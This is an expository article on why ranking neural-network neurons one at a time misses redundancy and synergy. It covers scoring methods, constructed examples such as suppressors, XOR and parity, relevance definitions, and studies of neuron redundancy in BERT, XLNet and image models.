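# Redundancy and Synergy Blind Spots of Univariate Neuron Rankings

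## How neurons are ranked one at a time, and what the ranking ignores

A univariate neuron ranking orders the neurons of a neural network by how closely each one, taken alone, follows a label, such as whether a passage is in French. Researchers use such rankings to find the few neurons that carry a concept inside a language model. They score every neuron and keep those with the highest scores. The procedure is quick and often works well, but it has two blind spots, which statisticians had described for other kinds of data before anyone applied the procedure to language models. Two neurons near the top may carry the same information, in which case the second adds nothing to the first. A neuron near the bottom may become informative when a classifier reads it together with another neuron.

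### Neurons, labels and probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer turns the token into a list of numbers, called its activation vector. A neuron is one coordinate of that vector, and the neuron's activation is the number at that coordinate for a given token. Multilingual BERT, a language model from Google, has 768 neurons in each layer, and Antverg and Belinkov (2021) ranked them all in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*.

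Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, use "neuron" more narrowly. They studied Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, and counted as neurons only the units in each layer's feed-forward block, measured just after a nonlinear function has acted on each unit separately. They argue that without this function, there is no reason for a feature to line up with one coordinate rather than with a direction that runs across many.

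A researcher looking for the neurons behind a feature also needs a labelled probing dataset, which is a set of texts marked to show where the feature is present. For French, Gurnee and colleagues took parliamentary proceedings in nine languages and averaged each neuron's activation over a whole sequence, so each sequence supplied one row of numbers and one label. The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones. If a dataset for "politician" contrasts politicians' names with random tokens, hardly any of which refer to people, a neuron that responds to people in general will distinguish the two groups just as well as one that responds to politicians.

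A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations, and a k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that may use at most k neurons. With k = 1 it tests a single neuron. Antverg and Belinkov write that knowing which neurons hold some piece of information might let people steer a model's output or shrink the model, and is of scientific interest in itself. Gurnee and colleagues argue that a probe with few inputs has little room to memorize accidental patterns in the data, so its success is better evidence that the model represents the feature explicitly.

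### Three scores and the top-k rule

The simplest score is the mean difference. Write x for a neuron's activation:

mean difference = (average of x over positive examples) − (average of x over negative examples)

Researchers usually rank neurons by the absolute value of the score, because a neuron whose activation drops whenever the feature appears is as useful to a classifier as one whose activation rises. Antverg and Belinkov extend the score to labels with more than two values by summing the absolute differences over all pairs of values.

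Correlation takes the neuron's spread into account. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, give the standard formula, with y for the label:

R = cov(x, y) / √(var(x) · var(y))

For a yes-or-no label, a neuron's correlation with the label equals its mean difference divided by its standard deviation and multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of positive examples. That last factor is the same for every neuron, so ranking by correlation is the same as ranking by mean difference divided by standard deviation. A neuron whose activation varies widely for reasons unrelated to the label can therefore rank first by mean difference but far lower by correlation.

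Both scores miss some dependencies. Suppose a neuron is either very high or very low on French text and middling on everything else. Its two averages may coincide, and both scores are then zero, although the neuron identifies French perfectly well. Mutual information catches such cases. It is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

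The sum runs over all pairs of values. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and it is at most 1 bit for a label that is positive half the time. It is difficult to estimate because activations are continuous and their true distribution is unknown. Researchers have to sort the activations into bins or, as Gurnee and colleagues did, use an approximation based on nearest neighbours.

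Whichever score is used, the next step is to sort the neurons and keep the k highest. Gurnee and colleagues then train a new logistic regression on those k. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) ranks neurons in Gemma, Llama and Qwen models by absolute mean difference on 113 yes-or-no tasks and keeps the top 1 to 32. Others apply the same step to sparse autoencoder features, which come from a second network that re-expresses the activation vector as a longer list of mostly zeros. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) selects these features by mean difference, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selects them by mutual information.

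### What two neurons give together

Each of these scores uses one neuron's activations and the labels, and nothing else. To see what that leaves out, take a label Y and two neurons A and B. Conditional mutual information, I(Y;B|A), is the number of bits that B adds about the label once A is known. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, define it through entropy, written H, which is the average uncertainty in a variable:

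I(Y;B|A) = H(Y|A) − H(Y|A,B)

The information from A alone is H(Y) − H(Y|A). Add the two lines and H(Y|A) cancels, which leaves H(Y) − H(Y|A,B), the information from the pair. This is the chain rule:

I(Y;A,B) = I(Y;A) + I(Y;B|A)

A univariate ranking measures the first term on the right but replaces the second, I(Y;B|A), with I(Y;B), the information B provides about Y without conditioning on A. I(Y;B) can be larger or smaller than I(Y;B|A).

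Let A be a neuron that is on for every positive example and off for every negative one, with the two classes equally common, and let B be an exact copy of A. Each neuron scores 1 bit, so their scores add up to 2. But A already determines the label, so I(Y;B|A) = 0 and the pair together gives only 1 + 0 = 1 bit. A top-2 list would include both neurons but provide no more information about the label than either neuron alone.

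Single scores can also underestimate what a pair of neurons reveals, as in an example of Timme and Lapish's with coins, recast here as neurons. Let the label be a fair coin flip. Neuron A is a second, independent flip, and neuron B is on whenever the label is positive or A is on. Alone, A carries 0 bits of information about the label and B carries about 0.31, because the label must be negative when B is off but is only somewhat more likely to be positive when B is on. When the two are read together, B matches the label exactly if A is off, and B is always on and gives no information if A is on. The pair therefore carries half a bit, about 0.19 more than the sum of the two scores. A contributes only by showing when B is informative, so any ranking by single scores puts A at the bottom. In the most extreme case, the exclusive-or, both neurons score zero but together determine the label completely.

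Redundancy is information about the label that two or more neurons each carry, so that it counts only once. Synergy is information about the label that is available only from the neurons' joint activations. The net balance between them is

I(Y;A,B) − I(Y;A) − I(Y;B)

which is −1 bit for the two copies and about +0.19 for the coins. Applying the chain rule in a different order gives a second form of the same quantity:

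I(A;B|Y) − I(A;B)

In this form, the first term is the information the two neurons share among examples with the same label, and the second is the information they share overall. Computing either term requires paired activations of A and B on the same examples, which no univariate score uses.

Ranking by mutual information is often said to assume that features are independent of each other, as in the survey *Feature Selection* (2016). The second form shows that this independence does not guarantee that the single scores add up. If A and B are independent, I(A;B) is zero and the balance cannot be negative, but it can still be positive, as it is for the exclusive-or. If they are instead independent within each class, the first term is zero and the balance cannot be positive. The single scores are sure to add up when both conditions hold, but that is a strong assumption for neurons in the same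 layer.

Neuroscientists have long used this balance for cells in the brain. *A unified approach to the study of temporal, correlational and rate coding* defines synergy between cells as the information from the whole ensemble minus the sum over single cells, the same sign as above. Other work calls the balance interaction information or co-information and flips the sign, so that a positive value means redundancy. With either sign, *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) explains, the balance is the difference between a redundancy term and a synergy term that can both be present at once. A pair with one bit of each has a balance of zero, just like a pair with neither. Distinguishing these two cases requires a four-part decomposition of the information.

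### Why people rank singly all the same

The obvious remedy is to score whole sets of neurons, but there are too many sets. A univariate ranking of the 768 coordinates of a BERT layer needs 768 scores and a sort, whereas those coordinates form 294,528 pairs and about 2.2 trillion sets of five. Finding the best set of size k is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance in time polynomial in the number of neurons.

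Peña and Nilsson prove in *On the Complexity of Discrete Feature Selection for Optimal Classification* that feature sets can have any strict ranking by lowest achievable error rate, as long as adding features to a set never raises that rate. So if a search skips even one set of size k, there is some distribution of data for which that set is the best of its size, by an arbitrarily large margin. Real activations may be much easier to search than this worst case, but the result rules out any shortcut that is guaranteed to work for every distribution.

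Gurnee and colleagues list a runtime of 0.29 seconds for selection by mean difference, 32 seconds for mutual information, and 53 seconds for a method that searches for the provably best set. For the last method, they first used mean difference to cut the candidates to 50 neurons, and they limited the search to one minute.

Joint scores need far more data as well as more computing time. If each neuron's activations are sorted into four bins, one neuron and a yes-or-no label have 8 joint states, while five neurons and the label have 2,048. Timme and Lapish report an informal rule of more than ten observations per state, which means over 80 examples for the single neuron and over 20,000 for the five. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* had at most about a thousand training examples per task. With so little data, a search over sets will find many that score very well by chance. Guyon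 and Elisseeff argue that ranking introduces bias because it ignores how variables combine, but may have considerably less variance and so resists overfitting. They also point out that if the variables are uncorrelated within each class, ranking by Fisher's criterion (the variance between classes divided by the variance within them) is optimal for Fisher's linear classifier.

### Two aims of selection

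Whether a top-k list is wrong depends on what the researcher wanted from it. Nilsson, Peña and colleagues (2007), in *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time*, distinguish finding the smallest set of features that allows the best possible classification from finding every feature that bears on the label at all, two problems that often go under one name. *A Review of Feature Selection Methods Based on Mutual Information* (2015) defines the first problem as finding the smallest sufficient set, where a set is sufficient if the remaining features add no information about the label once the set is known.

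*The All Relevant Feature Selection using Random Forest* (2011) illustrates the difference with genes. A diagnostic test needs only a minimal set of genes, but someone trying to understand how a cancer arises wants all the genes involved. Similarly, someone who wants to detect French text with little compute needs only a sufficient set of neurons, but someone who wants to remove a piece of knowledge from a model needs the full list, because any neuron left out may still supply it. Gurnee and colleagues may have run into this when they disabled individual neurons that tracked facts about people, such as their occupation, and found very little effect on the model's answers. They suggest that either the model had computed the fact earlier or other neurons made up for the loss, but their experiment does not show which.

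Redundancy is therefore a flaw in a ranking only under the first aim, finding the smallest set. A full inventory should include both copies of a neuron. Peña and Nilsson show that, under mild assumptions and when the distribution is known, one can find the smallest set without an exhaustive search by testing each feature once and dropping it if the error rate without it is no higher. One of the assumptions is that every combination of feature values can occur, which excludes exact copies. If exact copies were allowed, the procedure would drop both, because removing either one while the other is present does not raise the error rate.

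Synergy causes ranking errors under either aim, because a neuron that scores zero alone may belong in the smallest set and certainly belongs in the inventory. Synergy also makes the inventory hard to complete. Nilsson and colleagues prove that finding all relevant features remains intractable even under assumptions that make finding the smallest set tractable. A feature may depend on the label only in combination with one particular group of other features, and there is no general way to identify that group without trying the possible groups.

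## Small constructed examples where ranking single variables fails

In a constructed example every probability is known, so any failure comes from the ranking and not from scarce data. Guyon and Elisseeff built a series of such examples from pairs of variables. They specify the class centres and describe the noise, and the error rates follow from the normal distribution. Here, each variable represents a neuron, the two classes are equally common, and "error" means the error rate of the best classifier that uses only the named neurons.

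### Pairs with identical scores

Neurons A and B both average −1 on negative examples and +1 on positive ones. Their activations are normally distributed within each class, with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier on A alone puts its threshold at 0 and errs on 15.9% of examples, and B alone does equally well. If the noise in the two neurons is independent, averaging them keeps the class means the same but divides the standard deviation by √2, which lowers the error to 7.9%. Adding the second neuron therefore halves the error, even though the two look redundant because they have the same scores and correlate at 0.5 over the whole dataset.

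The gain depends on how the noise in one neuron relates to the noise in the other. Write ρ for the correlation between A and B among examples of the same class, and Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Then

error of the pair = Φ(−√(2 / (1 + ρ)))

| Correlation within each class (ρ) | Error, A alone | Error, B alone | Error, A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.8% |
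| 0.5 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 12.4% |
| 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 7.9% |
| −0.5 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| −0.99 | 15.9% | 15.9% | practically 0 |

Averaging the two neurons cancels noise that pushes them in opposite directions, leaving almost only the label signal, but it cannot remove noise that pushes both the same way. Guyon and Elisseeff plot a case near each of these extremes.

No univariate score can distinguish the five pairs in these rows. In every pair, each neuron has a mean difference of 2, a correlation of 0.71 with the label, and about 0.49 bits of mutual information with it.

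Discarding neurons that correlate strongly with each other does not reliably fix the ranking because, as Guyon and Elisseeff point out, two variables can complement each other even when their correlation, positive or negative, is very high. Suppose the class centres move in to (−0.3, −0.3) and (0.3, 0.3) while ρ stays at −0.99. Classification using either neuron alone now has a 38% error rate, and the two correlate at −0.83 over the whole dataset. Using both neurons reduces the error rate to about one in 90,000. A filter based only on the size of the correlation would discard one of these neurons. Similarly, *Mutual Information, Synergy and Some Curious Phenomena for Simple Channels*, by Kontoyiannis and Lucena, shows that two correlated noisy versions of a signal are often more informative than two independent ones with the same level of noise.

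The statistician W. G. Cochran had studied the normal case in 1962. Elashoff, Elashoff and Goldman summarize his results in a 1967 paper, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. If the variables are independent within each class and have equal variances, the best k variables together are simply the k best single ones, so ranking works. For a correlated pair, negative correlation always lowers the error, while positive correlation raises it unless it is high enough. For two neurons with mean differences d₁ and d₂ and equal variances, "high enough" means

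ρ > 2d₁d₂ / (d₁² + d₂²)

If the two mean differences are equal, the right-hand side is 1 and positive correlation never helps. If one is twice the other, correlation starts to help above 0.8. The threshold approaches zero as d₂ does, and when d₂ is zero, any correlation helps, even though the second neuron has no relation to the label.

### A neuron that carries only noise

A neuron of this last kind is a suppressor neuron. Let the label Y be −1 or +1 and let N be normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, independent of the label. Set

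A = Y + N  
B = N

A probe on A alone misclassifies 15.9% of examples, as before. B has a mean difference of 0 between classes, and its correlation and mutual information with the label Y are also 0, so every univariate ranking puts it last. But A − B = Y, so a linear probe with a weight of 1 on A and −1 on B makes no errors. By the chain rule, A provides about 0.49 bits of information about Y, and B provides the remaining 0.51 bits once A is known.

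Such a pair could arise if one neuron's activation rose both for French and for long sentences, while another neuron's activation followed sentence length alone. If French and non-French sentences in the dataset had the same average length and varied equally in length, the length neuron would score zero for French. Subtracting its activation from the first neuron's would still make French easier to detect, because it would remove variation due to sentence length.

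The example also works with partial cancellation. In Guyon and Elisseeff's version, one variable has the same distribution in both classes, a second partially separates them, and the noise in the two variables has correlation ρ. If the useful neuron has a mean difference of 2 between classes and a standard deviation of 1 within each class, the pair's error is Φ(−1/√(1 − ρ²)), which is 12.4% for ρ = 0.5 and 1.1% for ρ = 0.9. The sign of ρ does not matter because the probe can either add or subtract the suppressor.

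Guyon and Elisseeff use this case to warn about a common compromise, in which a researcher first discards the lowest-ranked variables and then searches the rest for good combinations. Gurnee and colleagues took this approach when they shortlisted 50 neurons before running an exact search, which could not find any suppressor left off the shortlist.

Suppressors also make a probe's weights harder to interpret. In the example, B's weight is as large as A's, so someone who took a large weight to mean that a neuron represents French would count B, the sentence-length neuron, as a French neuron.

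### Exclusive-or and parity

With a suppressor, at least one of the two neurons has a visible score. The exclusive-or (XOR) removes even that. The label is 1 when exactly one of two neurons is on:

| A | B | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four rows are equally likely, the label is 1 half the time whether A is on or off, so A carries 0 bits about the label, and so does B. Together they determine the label and carry 1 bit. Guyon and Elisseeff draw a continuous version with four clusters of points at the corners of a square. The two classes overlap completely when projected onto either axis, although they are visibly separate in the plane.

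A linear probe cannot exploit this. It would need weights w₁ and w₂ and an intercept b that give a positive total for both rows labelled 1 and a negative total for both rows labelled 0. Adding the two positive conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, while adding the two negative ones gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, a contradiction. A straight line can get at most three of the four corners right, and logistic regression, the usual choice for a k-sparse probe, performs only at chance. Its training loss is convex (bowl-shaped), and at zero weights the slope along each neuron's weight is proportional to that neuron's mean difference. Both mean differences are zero here, so zero weights minimize the loss.

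The same argument applies to groups of any size. If every neuron in a group has a mean difference of zero, logistic regression gains nothing from the group, however much information the neurons carry jointly. A suppressor helps a linear probe only when the group also includes a neuron with a nonzero mean difference.

Whether a ranking has "missed" an XOR neuron therefore depends on which classifiers the researcher allows. Someone building a linear probe loses nothing by leaving out both neurons, but someone asking what information the layer holds misses a full bit. A linear probe can recover that bit if it receives the product AB as a third input, because the label equals A + B − 2AB. Guyon and Elisseeff recommend adding such products when a researcher suspects that features depend on each other, as far as computing resources allow. But a layer has as many such products as it has pairs of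 neurons, and each one is another chance for an accidental fit. The function is also not hard for a neural network, since a layer of two rectified units can compute it, but whether trained networks use such codes is an empirical question.

XOR is the two-bit case of parity. In n-bit parity, the label is 1 when an odd number of the n neurons are on. If any one neuron is hidden, the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the others show. Any n − 1 neurons therefore carry 0 bits of information about the label, while all n together carry 1 bit. Scoring all pairs would find an XOR but miss three-bit parity, scoring all triples would miss four-bit parity, and so on.

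John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, tested ID3 on a dataset with ten binary features, of which five determined the label by parity and five were random. ID3 builds decision trees by repeatedly picking the most informative single feature. They trained it on 100 examples and tested it on all 1,024 possible ones. With all ten features, its error was 50%, no better than chance. Backward elimination, which starts from the full set and removes one feature at a time according to how accurate the resulting trees are, reduced the error to 0%.

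Removing features probably helped so much because 100 examples cover each of the 32 combinations of the five parity bits about three times, but cover less than a tenth of the 1,024 combinations of all ten features. Greedy forward selection, which builds a set by adding the feature that most improves it at each step, has nothing to guide it toward the parity bits, because no single bit or smaller set of them predicts better than chance until all five are included.

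### The best pair can leave out the best neuron

Correlated noise and XOR both involve neurons that depend on each other within a class. It would be natural to expect that ranking is safe without such dependence, as Cochran had shown for normal variables with equal variances. Elashoff, Elashoff and Goldman showed that the expectation fails for variables that are only on or off. Their example has three, all independent within each class:

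| Neuron | On for negatives | On for positives | Error alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 95% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 4% | 90% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 1% | 80% | 10.5% |

The two top-ranked neurons, 1 and 2, together misclassify 3.2% of examples, while neurons 1 and 3 misclassify only 2.0%. Neuron 3 is often off for positives but rarely on for negatives, so it can detect positives that neuron 1 misses without adding many false positives.

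Elashoff and her co-authors give a formula that shows exactly what the ranking overlooks. Let l be a neuron's rate of being on for positives minus its rate for negatives, which for an on-off neuron is its mean difference. Let h be half the gap between its miss rate and its false-alarm rate. If the decision depends on both neurons and their errors lean the same way, the pair's error is

½ [ (1 − l₁)/2 + (1 − l₂)/2 − l₁|h₂| − l₂|h₁| ]

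Used alone, a neuron has error (1 − l)/2, so h does not affect its rank. In a pair, however, lopsided errors help. If two neurons err only by missing positives, the rule "positive if either is on" corrects misses without adding false alarms.

In this example the best single neuron is still in the best pair. Toussaint (1971), in *Note on optimal selection of independent binary-valued features for pattern recognition*, found a case where it is not, again with binary features that are independent within each class. Thomas Cover showed in 1974 that the best pair can even be two independent copies of the worse measurement. For example, suppose neuron C is wrong on 20% of positives and 20% of negatives. Neuron D is never on for negatives and is on for 55% of positives, so it errs on 22.5% of examples overall. Let C′ and D′ be neurons with the same rates as C and D and with independent errors.

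| Neurons used | Error |
|---|---|
| C | 20% |
| D | 22.5% |
| C and C′ | 20% |
| C and D | 14.5% |
| D and D′ | 10.1% |

Adding C′ to C does not help, because the decision stays the same when the two agree and the classifier has to guess when they disagree. D and D′ together miss a positive only when both are off, which happens for 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, of positives and 10.1% of all examples. The best pair therefore excludes the best single neuron, while pairing two neurons of that neuron's kind gives the worst result.

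The ranking here also depends on the score. Mean difference ranks C above D, at 0.60 against 0.55. Mutual information ranks D above C, at 0.35 bits against 0.28, because D is conclusive whenever it is on. Using this score would therefore have led to the right pair, but switching scores does not always help. In the three-neuron example, mutual information still ranks neuron 2 above neuron 3, and the two competing pairs carry almost the same information, about 0.89 bits, although one has more than 1.5 times the error rate of the other.

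Dependence between on-off neurons can also have different effects than in the normal case. Elashoff and her co-authors found that positive correlation sometimes improves a pair and negative correlation sometimes harms it. Under the "either is on" rule, positive correlation among negative examples helps because the neurons' false alarms tend to overlap, so the pair misclassifies fewer negatives in total, while positive correlation among positive examples hurts because the neurons tend to miss the same ones, so neither can make up for the other. A single correlation computed over the whole dataset mixes these two effects.

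A top-ranked feature can also make a learning program less accurate. John and colleagues built a dataset whose label is positive when A₀ and A₁ are both on or when B₀ and B₁ are both on. They added one random feature and one that matches the label 75% of the time. Each of the four defining features alone matches the label only 69% of the time, so the 75% feature ranks first. A top-4 list would contain it and only three of the defining features. If the 75% feature's mismatches are random, the best classifier using that list errs on 9.4% of examples, while the best classifier using the four defining features makes no errors. C4.5, a successor to ID3, had an error rate of 18.8% with all six features, and backward elimination reduced it to 0%.

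In *On the Possible Orderings in the Measurement Selection Problem*, Cover and Van Campenhout (1977) proved that feature sets can have almost any order of error rates when the measurements are normally distributed. Peña and Nilsson later proved the same for discrete measurements. With three neurons, for instance, each of the six possible orders of the single neurons can occur with each of the six possible orders of the pairs, so knowing how the neurons rank individually does not rule out any order of the pairs.

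Their construction uses two normal distributions with opposite means and the same covariance, for which the best classifier is linear. The worst case can therefore occur without an XOR, and it applies in full to linear probes. Earlier versions of the result for discrete features relied on choosing how many values each feature could take. Peña and Nilsson proved the result without that choice, so it holds even for neurons that are only on or off.

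### Strong and weak relevance

If a feature's score, whether high or low, can't settle whether the feature belongs in a set, the definition of "relevant" must refer to the other features. John and colleagues developed such a definition by testing older ones on an example they call Correlated XOR, which has five binary features. X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, and X₅ is always the opposite of X₃, which leaves eight equally likely cases. The label is the XOR of X₁ and X₂. X₄ can replace X₂ because it determines X₂'s value. X₃ and X₅ do not affect the label.

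They tried four definitions, and each gave an awkward answer:

- A feature is relevant if it appears in every logical formula for the label. Only X₁ qualifies, because a formula can use X₄ instead of X₂ or the reverse.
- A feature is relevant if knowing its value changes the probability of the label. This is the criterion behind univariate rankings by mutual information, and no feature meets it.
- A feature is relevant if knowing its value changes the joint probability of the label and all other features. Every feature qualifies, even X₃, simply because X₃ fixes X₅.
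- A feature is relevant if it changes the probability of the label once all other features are known. Again only X₁ qualifies.

Selecting only X₁ is of little use for prediction, since X₁ alone carries 0 bits of information about the label. John and colleagues therefore distinguish two degrees of relevance. A feature is strongly relevant if it adds information about the label when all the other features are known. It is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant but adds information given at least one smaller set of the others. All remaining features are irrelevant.

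| Feature | Bits alone | Bits added to all the others | Most bits added to any set | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | strong |
| X₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | weak |
| X₄ | 0 | 0 | 1 | weak |
| X₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| X₅ | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

In the earlier examples, the suppressor is strongly relevant even though its score is zero, as long as no other neuron carries the same noise. The two exact copies of an informative neuron are each only weakly relevant despite their perfect scores. A good predictor needs every strongly relevant feature and some of the weakly relevant ones, and it is hard to choose which weakly relevant ones to include.

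John and colleagues concede that exactly opposite features are unlikely in practice, but note that ordinary ways of encoding data have the same effect. A four-valued attribute such as colour is often encoded for a neural network as four indicators, exactly one of which is on. Any three determine the fourth, so no single indicator is strongly relevant, even if colour determines the label.

They also caution against making the smallest sufficient set the goal in itself. In a table of medical records, a patient's social security number is enough to identify every diagnosis, so a program looking for the smallest sufficient set will select it and discard the symptoms. A classifier trained on that number would be useless for new patients. Redundant features can also be worth keeping when many values are missing, because one can substitute for another.

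For neurons, the two degrees of relevance correspond to two common tests. A univariate score measures how informative a neuron is on its own. Removing the neuron and refitting the probe on the rest measures what it adds to all the others. X₂ and X₄ each score zero on both tests, yet removing both from a classifier's inputs lowers its accuracy from perfect to chance.

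## Redundant neurons in BERT and XLNet

Constructed examples show how redundancy affects a ranking, but not how common redundancy is in trained networks. In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) measured it in the base versions of BERT and XLNet, two language models that are small by today's standards. Each model has an embedding layer and 12 other layers, with 768 neurons per layer and 9,984 in total.

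### Correlation clustering

Dalvi and colleagues ran the models on about 44,000 tokens of English text and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. They then computed the correlation between each pair of neurons, which gives a matrix with 9,984 rows and columns, and turned the correlations into distances:

distance(A, B) = 1 − |corr(A, B)|

Taking the absolute value makes two neurons close if one is the negative of the other, since flipping the sign of an activation loses no information. A clustering algorithm, which uses no task labels, starts with each neuron in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose members are closest on average, until that distance exceeds a threshold, c_t. Merging requires an average absolute correlation of at least about 0.7 when c_t = 0.3, but only about 0.3 when c_t = 0.7.

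To test whether the clusters contained redundant neurons, they kept one random neuron from each cluster and trained linear classifiers on those alone. They did this for 11 tasks. Four involve labelling words, for example by part of speech, and seven concern whole sentences, for example whether two questions mean the same thing. For the sentence tasks they first fine-tuned the model and then clustered activations at a special token that represents the sentence. The averages for BERT were:

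| Threshold c_t | Average correlation needed to merge | Neurons kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no merging | 9,984 | 88.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 4,935 | 88.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2,800 | 88.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1,488 | 88.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1,050 | 86.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 659 | 72.5% |

The paper's best-known figure, that 85% of BERT's neurons are redundant, uses a threshold of 0.7. This is a loose standard, because neurons that correlate at 0.3 can count as redundant even though they share only 9% of their variance. At the stricter threshold of 0.3, about half the neurons are redundant.

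The paper gives 92% for XLNet and concludes that XLNet is the more redundant model, but that figure averages only the four word-labelling tasks. BERT also reaches 92% on those tasks. Over all 11 tasks, the paper's detailed results give about 85% for XLNet, the same as for BERT.

At c_t = 0.3, about 95% of clusters had all their members in one layer or in neighbouring layers. This may be because many clusters follow a single coordinate across layers. For part-of-speech tagging, at the looser thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8, BERT's neurons formed 792 and 764 clusters and XLNet's formed 833 and 773, all close to 768, the width of one layer. Each transformer layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so a given coordinate tends to keep much of its value from one layer to the next. If every coordinate formed a single cluster running through all 13 layers, 12 of every 13 neurons (92%) would count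 as redundant, even if no two neurons within a layer were alike. Dalvi and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but if it is right, their figure matters mainly for rankings that pool all layers and has little bearing on a top-k list from one layer.

### How many neurons a task needs

Dalvi and colleagues also tested how few neurons each task needs. They ranked all 9,984 neurons with the method from *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018), which trains one linear classifier on all neurons and orders them by the size of their weights. They then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that kept at least 97% of the full score. BERT needed 290 neurons for part-of-speech tagging, 750 for dividing sentences into phrases, 30 for judging sentiment and 10 for detecting duplicate questions. XLNet's numbers were similar, and no task needed more than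 750 neurons in either model. They therefore reported, as their second headline figure, that at least 92% of neurons are redundant for any given task.

This figure includes both redundant neurons and, as the paper explicitly states, neurons that are irrelevant to the task. Nouns can be tagged without a neuron that tracks sentence length or a second copy of a noun detector, but only the copy could replace a neuron on the list.

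They combined both kinds of reduction in a procedure that keeps only the lower layers a task needs, clusters their neurons, retains one neuron per cluster and then ranks the remaining neurons. For part-of-speech tagging with BERT, this cut the classifier's inputs from 9,984 to 2,304 and then to 300, while accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.9%.

### Copies in a top-k list

A univariate ranking has no such clustering step, so a neuron's copies rank right beside it. Suppose three clues help identify French: articles such as "le", accented letters and typical word endings. Eight nearly identical neurons respond to the articles and score 0.80 each, four respond to the accents and score 0.75 each, and one responds to the endings and scores 0.70. The top 10 will hold eight neurons for articles, two for accents and none for endings, even though three neurons, one per clue, would cover all three clues.

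Such a list also inflates any count of "French neurons", since the ten neurons carry only two distinct signals. In BERT, the average cluster for part-of-speech tagging has about four neurons at c_t = 0.3 and nearly 13 at c_t = 0.7. A list of 100 neurons made up of whole, average-sized clusters would represent about 26 clusters at the stricter threshold (0.3) and eight at the looser one (0.7). A researcher who reports that 100 neurons encode a property should also report how strongly those neurons correlate with each other.

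The extra places are wasted if the copies are exact, but noisy copies let a classifier average out errors, as in the two-neuron example, where averaging halved the error rate. With a within-class correlation of 0.5, however, going from one copy to ten reduces the error only from 15.9% to 8.9%, and more copies can never bring it below 7.9%. BERT's results show no general benefit from keeping all the noisy copies. With 792 neurons instead of 9,984, part-of-speech accuracy rose from 95.7% to 96.2%, perhaps because a classifier with fewer inputs overfits less. On a sentence-similarity task, the result fell from 89.5% to 87.8%.

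### Selected neurons against random ones

Dalvi and colleagues did not compare their reduced sets with random sets of the same size, so their results do not show that accuracy was preserved because of the clustering. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) tested random sets of neurons within a single layer of image models. They trained linear probes for new tasks on random subsets of the 2,048 neurons in the next-to-last layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. Probes on a random 20% of the neurons came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Different random draws gave almost the same accuracy.

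The amount of redundancy depended on the task and the layer's width. Keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy required only 10% of the neurons for CIFAR10, but 80% for a dataset with 102 kinds of flower. When ResNet50 was retrained with only eight neurons in that layer, a probe needed over 90% of the layer to come close to full accuracy. The accuracy lost by dropping neurons was concentrated in a few classes, which average accuracy doesn't show.

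Nanda and colleagues call this "diffused redundancy". It does not require any neuron to copy another. Once k exceeded about 20% of the layer, k random neurons performed about as well as the top k principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. This suggests that the neurons mix a limited number of shared signals. If 1,000 neurons each mixed the same 50 independent signals in different random proportions, two of them would typically correlate at only around 0.1. Correlation clustering would therefore merge few of them, yet almost any 50 would determine the other 950. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues found about as much redundancy in networks trained with a penalty on correlations between neurons as in networks trained without one.

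If information is spread this widely, choosing neurons carefully should matter most when a probe may use very few. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, found this pattern in three language models with seven to eight billion parameters. They tried to predict, from activations at the end of a question, whether the model's answer would be false. Their neurons are feed-forward units after the nonlinearity, and their score is a variant of mean difference that also takes into account the size of a neuron's output weights. They trained probes on several thousand top-ranked neurons, on equally many random ones and on equally many from the bottom of the ranking. The results below are the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is chance:

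| Neurons used | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Bottom-ranked | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

The ranking carried some information, since the bottom-ranked neurons were almost useless, but random sets did slightly better than the top-ranked neurons. This would be expected if the top-ranked neurons largely repeat each other while a random set is more varied. Derogar Odolou and colleagues suspect overlap among the high-ranking neurons in later layers but did not measure it. The random sets also came from all layers, whereas the ranking favoured upper ones, which may account for part of the difference.

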